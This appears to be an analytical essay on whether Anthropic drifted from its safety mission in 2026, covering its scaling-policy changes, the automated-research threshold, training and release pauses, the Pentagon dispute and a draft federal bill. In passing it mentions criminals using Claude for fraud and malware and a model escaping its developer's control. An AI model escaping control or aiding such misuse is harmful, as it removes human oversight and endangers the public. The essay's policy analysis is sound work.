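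Cyberattacks had never been a formal category in the RSP, and version 3.0 had removed the remaining references to them only six weeks earlier. Anthropic therefore gave up general sales of its best model without any rule requiring it to. Limited access also suits a company short of computing power, so safety may not have been the only motive. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic's managers were cautious in April 2026, but it also shows that the written policy did not cover a danger serious enough to stop a launch.

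In the autumn Anthropic approached a threshold in the policy. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it sees AI capabilities improving twice as fast as before, or expects them to, and a plausible cause is that AI is automating much of the research. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but calls it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold.

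METR calculated that the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range for the overall acceleration as roughly 1.3 to 3. That range is too wide to tell from the measurements alone whether Anthropic has passed a limit of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought it already had. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

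On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, it told them that it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the news in an amendment to the prospectus but no separate announcement. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. Acting on a forecast is sensible, because evidence of faster progress is available only after the research has happened. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most heavily, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

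Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to pause. Anthropic has to pursue ambitious security research, keep comprehensive records of its AI development, test its models' alignment and submit its reports to outside review. It must delay a model for safety only if it has a clear lead over every competitor or all its close competitors have shown they can contain catastrophic risks. Neither condition seems to have held in November 2026.

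### What Anthropic paused on 30 November

Until then, Anthropic had mostly argued for a coordinated slowdown. Quartz (2026) reported in June that the company had not called for a unilateral pause, because one lab stopping would only change who led the field. In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, having democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and seeking coordination with China while keeping export controls. Anthropic adopted only the first proposal on its own.

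Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further on 30 November. He proposed a law built on risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement and a slower frontier. He also listed steps that Anthropic had taken alone. News reports tended to run these together. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, for instance, gave the release pause a length of six weeks, but that figure belongs to a delay in training. The steps that slow Anthropic down are these:

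| Activity | What changed | Length or condition |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Paused | Until the classifiers that block misuse improve; no end date |
| Internal use of one frontier model | Limited | While Anthropic tested it further and strengthened its monitoring |
| Pretraining of the next model | Moved from November to January | At least six weeks; longer if safety and security progress is unsatisfactory |
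| Using a new frontier model to improve its successors | Experimental waiting period | 14 days after training |

Pretraining is the first stage of training. Amodei announced no halt to later stages, so Anthropic can keep refining models it has already pretrained. The release pause does not affect Claude models already on sale. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the training delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay was meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft.

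One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out. The staff changes are harder to dismiss. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Amodei wants lawmakers to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model can help build the next one, but Anthropic's own waiting period is less than a quarter as long.

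Amodei called six weeks a "very substantial" delay, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to Ortutay. One day's trading proves little, but it doesn't support the fear that a delay would immediately hurt the share price.

Anthropic delayed both training and releases without waiting for its rivals, so Mowshowitz was literally wrong when he concluded from the prospectus in October that it would not slow down alone. But the six-week training delay fits within the usual gap between the leading American companies, and Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. In December Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic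 sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes does not. The release pause could be more expensive than the training delay because it has no end date, but Anthropic alone decides when its classifiers are good enough to end it.

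## Do the changes show drift or a consistent strategy?

By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had withdrawn its pause commitment, raised money from the Gulf and listed its shares, but it had also withheld one model and delayed training another. People who agree on these facts disagree about what they mean. Some think the company is drifting from its mission, while others think it is carrying out its original plan. Some critics think that plan was wrong from the start. Others believe Anthropic's leaders are sincere but are giving way to pressure anyway.

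### Promises that became expensive

People who believe Anthropic has drifted point to promises it made early and dropped as they became expensive to keep. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". Later versions omit this commitment, and Anthropic did not list its removal among the changes. Anthropic's spending contracts have since made a long pause very hard to afford.

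Critics also doubt that Anthropic is open about its conduct. Until July 2024, severance agreements barred some former employees from criticising the company and from revealing the ban. After an outsider exposed the practice, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic was removing these terms and would not enforce them against anyone with safety concerns. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, who had signed one, replied that his had explicitly forbidden him from mentioning it.

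Former staff also describe a change in culture. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, interviewed three of them and two others familiar with the company, and reports that Anthropic has at times struggled to stay safety-conscious as it has grown. It began as a small group of researchers, mostly from the AI safety community, and now employs more than 5,000 people. Any organisation that grew so fast would probably have this trouble, so these accounts don't show that commercial pressure caused it.

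Steven Adler, who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knows think it is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Adler used to work at OpenAI, not Anthropic, so his remarks are better evidence of how far Anthropic's reputation has fallen among safety researchers than of what happens inside the company.

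### The plan as its defenders describe it

Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top on safety" and remains true to its vision. On this account, Anthropic always aimed to be at the frontier and influence it, and investors, releases and revised policies are all means to that end. *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic's March 2023 essay, provides some evidence for this. In it, the company warned that too much caution could leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Readers could therefore expect Anthropic to weigh caution against its position in the field.

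The same essay says Anthropic must make "every effort" to avoid speeding up the release of dangerous technology, so both sides can quote it. It appeared two years after the company's founding, in the month Claude went on sale. Amodei told Kahn in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that at the start, "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money". The founders may well have expected to need customers, but they seem to have worked out the commercial half of the strategy later.

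Kahn argues in the profile that the focus on safety has helped Anthropic win large business customers. If so, the company's mission and income conflict less often than critics suppose, and rivals have a reason to copy its approach. OpenAI and Google DeepMind apparently did, with policies similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

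Dubach's *Two Anthropics* warns that big laboratories under the same regulatory pressure may have developed these policies in parallel. Dubach also thinks rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic once it competes seriously with them for revenue. That is debatable, because a company losing customers to a more careful rival would seem to have more reason to copy that rival.

### A bad plan from the start

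Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the independent research group AI Now Institute, thinks Anthropic has always fallen short on safety. She thinks its first safety policy focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from existing AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have also used Claude in fraud schemes and in attempts to write malware. Khlaaf says Anthropic is now dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer serves its interests, to show that it is "open for business".

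Other critics do worry about catastrophe, and blame Anthropic's founders for bringing it closer. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020, he and several future co-founders published research showing that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. This encouraged others to build larger models. The founders later justified Anthropic by saying powerful AI was coming anyway. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao disputes that it was. She reports that Google's leaders did not commit heavily to such models until ChatGPT alarmed them, and argues that Anthropic came to differ from OpenAI only in style.

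If Hao is right, the founders treated a race they had helped to start as inevitable. The dispute is partly about how much they sped up the technology's arrival. Google and DeepMind were training very large language models by 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the technology would probably have arrived without Amodei's team, perhaps some years later. A few years could still matter a great deal to researchers who need time to make AI safe. But this is a complaint about the original mission, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has drifted from it.

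### Sincere people under pressure

The remaining view is that managers at a frontier company can talk themselves into one reasonable-sounding concession after another, even without bad faith or a bad plan, because they face rivals, investors and payrolls every day. Employees who can't accept a concession leave, and the people who remain find the next one easier to accept.

There is good evidence that the people involved are sincere. The journalist Manthorpe found in *Notes on Anthropic* that the company's dire warnings come from the top and are repeated by staff throughout the organisation, which he thinks makes them unlikely to be a marketing invention. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. He wrote in September that Anthropic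 is trying its best but "we do not yet have a plan to ...".

Hubinger was answering Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned. Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic, where he had spent three years in total, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the safety work was inadequate to the pressure, not fake, because researchers who see the danger carry on, believing that a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Stanciuc calls this "not hypocrisy but a trap".

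Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society at large, and he did not name a particular decision.

Both men knew the company from inside, and Coxon gave up his stock options by resigning two months before they would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones with little human work.

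Two resignations among thousands of employees can't show how common such doubts are. They also support the idea of a trap better than the idea of drift, since Coxon condemned both companies alike and Sharma wrote about pressure in general. Incentives can explain almost anything a frontier company might do, but the explanation becomes more specific when applied to timing. Anthropic relaxed its rule on insiders, and later a threshold for automated research, when a model was close to triggering each one. That is what one would expect if people find the arguments against a rule more convincing once the rule is about to restrict them.

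### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

The best evidence against drift is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two that had always applied to the Pentagon's use of Claude, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

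On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Two days later Amodei (2026) replied in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request".

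Amodei called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He objected more narrowly to fully autonomous weapons, which he said "may prove critical for our national defense", because he thought current AI was too unreliable to select and attack targets without human involvement.

President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results:

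| Court | Date | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court, San Francisco | 27 August 2026 | Struck down one designation and the wider bans as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views |
| Federal appeals court, Washington | 25 September 2026 | Upheld the other designation, 2–1 |

The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as Judge Gregory Katsas put it (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco had found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because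 in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the government (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

A military that depends on software has an understandable reason to reject terms it can't override. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had told him that the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. Anthropic says it has never believed that a private company should take part in operational decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its two usage limits.

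Whoever is right about the law, Anthropic kept a limit it had stated in advance and lost business as a result. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars and damaged its reputation before its stock market listing, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Its revenue grew quickly anyway, but its managers couldn't have counted on that in February. The refusal is hard to reconcile with Khlaaf's picture of a company telling customers it is open for business. It is also hard to reconcile with Hao's view that Anthropic differs from OpenAI only in style, since OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

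Common Dreams reported that employees and outside experts praised Amodei for standing on principle. Such praise helps with recruitment, but it seems too small a benefit to justify a fight with the US government if Anthropic cared only about its reputation.

But the two limits govern what a customer may do with Claude. They do not slow the development of more powerful models, which worries most people who accuse Anthropic of drift. They are also purely contractual, since Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude or enforce the limits technically.

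### The bill Anthropic took to Congress

Anthropic has long argued that leading the field gives it influence over lawmakers, so its lobbying is a fairly direct test of that strategy. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate committee that developers should have to test and audit their models during training and release only those that pass. A year later Anthropic asked California's legislators to narrow SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill. It wanted the state to be able to sue only when a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, not over poor precautions alone.

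Legislators made most of the changes Anthropic had requested. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the company never formally endorsed it. Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a lighter California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating a confidential draft of a federal bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the bill's terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators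 would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the government would have to prove the danger in court, that evaluators would need no licence and that the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates were furious. The journalist Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. He argued that it could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today, and that passing it could end the chance of a stronger law. He thought it looked like business interests had won out over safety.

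Anthropic admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, but defended the rest. A spokesperson said the draft reflected proposals the company had publicly advocated since June. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices at their request. He added that the draft left out some measures the company wants in law, including Amodei's ideas for slowing frontier AI development, because they were too new to put into legislative language.

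Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that everyone understands a circulated bill to be a request, not a complete wish list. He argues that by offering weak terms, Anthropic signalled that it would accept a compromise he now finds unacceptable.

A confidential draft is better evidence of what a company will settle for than its public essays, because the company did not write the draft for the public. This draft doesn't show why Anthropic asked for so little. Anthropic may have wanted to protect its business, or it may have thought a stronger bill would fail.

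Anthropic had asked for a similar test of imminent harm in 2024, when it was a much smaller company, so the draft is not simple evidence of recent drift either. The bigger retreat came between Amodei's Senate testimony and that request. By 2026, Anthropic had changed its estimate of how fast AI was advancing, but its draft did not become correspondingly stricter. The law Amodei proposed on 30 November, six weeks after the leak, went further than the draft.

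### Can the two be told apart?

If staying at the frontier justifies almost any concession, Anthropic's founding plan would lead to the same conduct as commercial ambition. Gulf money, looser rules and a mild federal bill are consistent with both, so they can't show whether the company has drifted or kept to its strategy.

Defenders have named some things that would count against their case. Anthropic wrote in a 2023 essay that if safety techniques proved unable to prevent a catastrophe, its job would be to sound the alarm and help stop the development of dangerous AI. It said it would act as though this might be the case until it had good evidence otherwise. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. His autumn essays on slowing frontier AI development are the kind of alarm the company promised in 2023.

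But neither statement specifies how much evidence would be enough, and Anthropic judges the evidence itself. The person who leads its alignment research has already said that the company has no plan for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. If the defenders don't think that is enough reason to stop, they should explain what would be.

The strategy also explains some of Anthropic's conduct much better than the rest. Staying at the frontier might require Anthropic to abandon its promise to budget for a pause, but not to leave the change out of its changelog or to forbid former employees from mentioning that they could not criticise the company. These last two steps are stronger evidence against the defenders than the fundraising is, because the strategy gives no reason for them.

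Critics can make their view just as hard to test. If they treat every concession as drift and every refusal as marketing, nothing Anthropic does could count in its favour. Drift is gradual, so a drifting company could still make a costly refusal, but critics' view can be tested only if they say in advance which limits they expect Anthropic to keep. For instance, they could predict that it will keep its limits on how customers use Claude, which lose it some customers, but relax its limits on how fast it builds new models, which affect the whole business.

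The last week of February 2026 fits that prediction closely. Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment on the 24th and refused the Pentagon on the 26th. Withholding Mythos Preview from general sale fits less well, since it cost Anthropic sales of its best model. The training delay announced in November is the hardest for critics to explain, because it slowed work on the next model, though by only six weeks.
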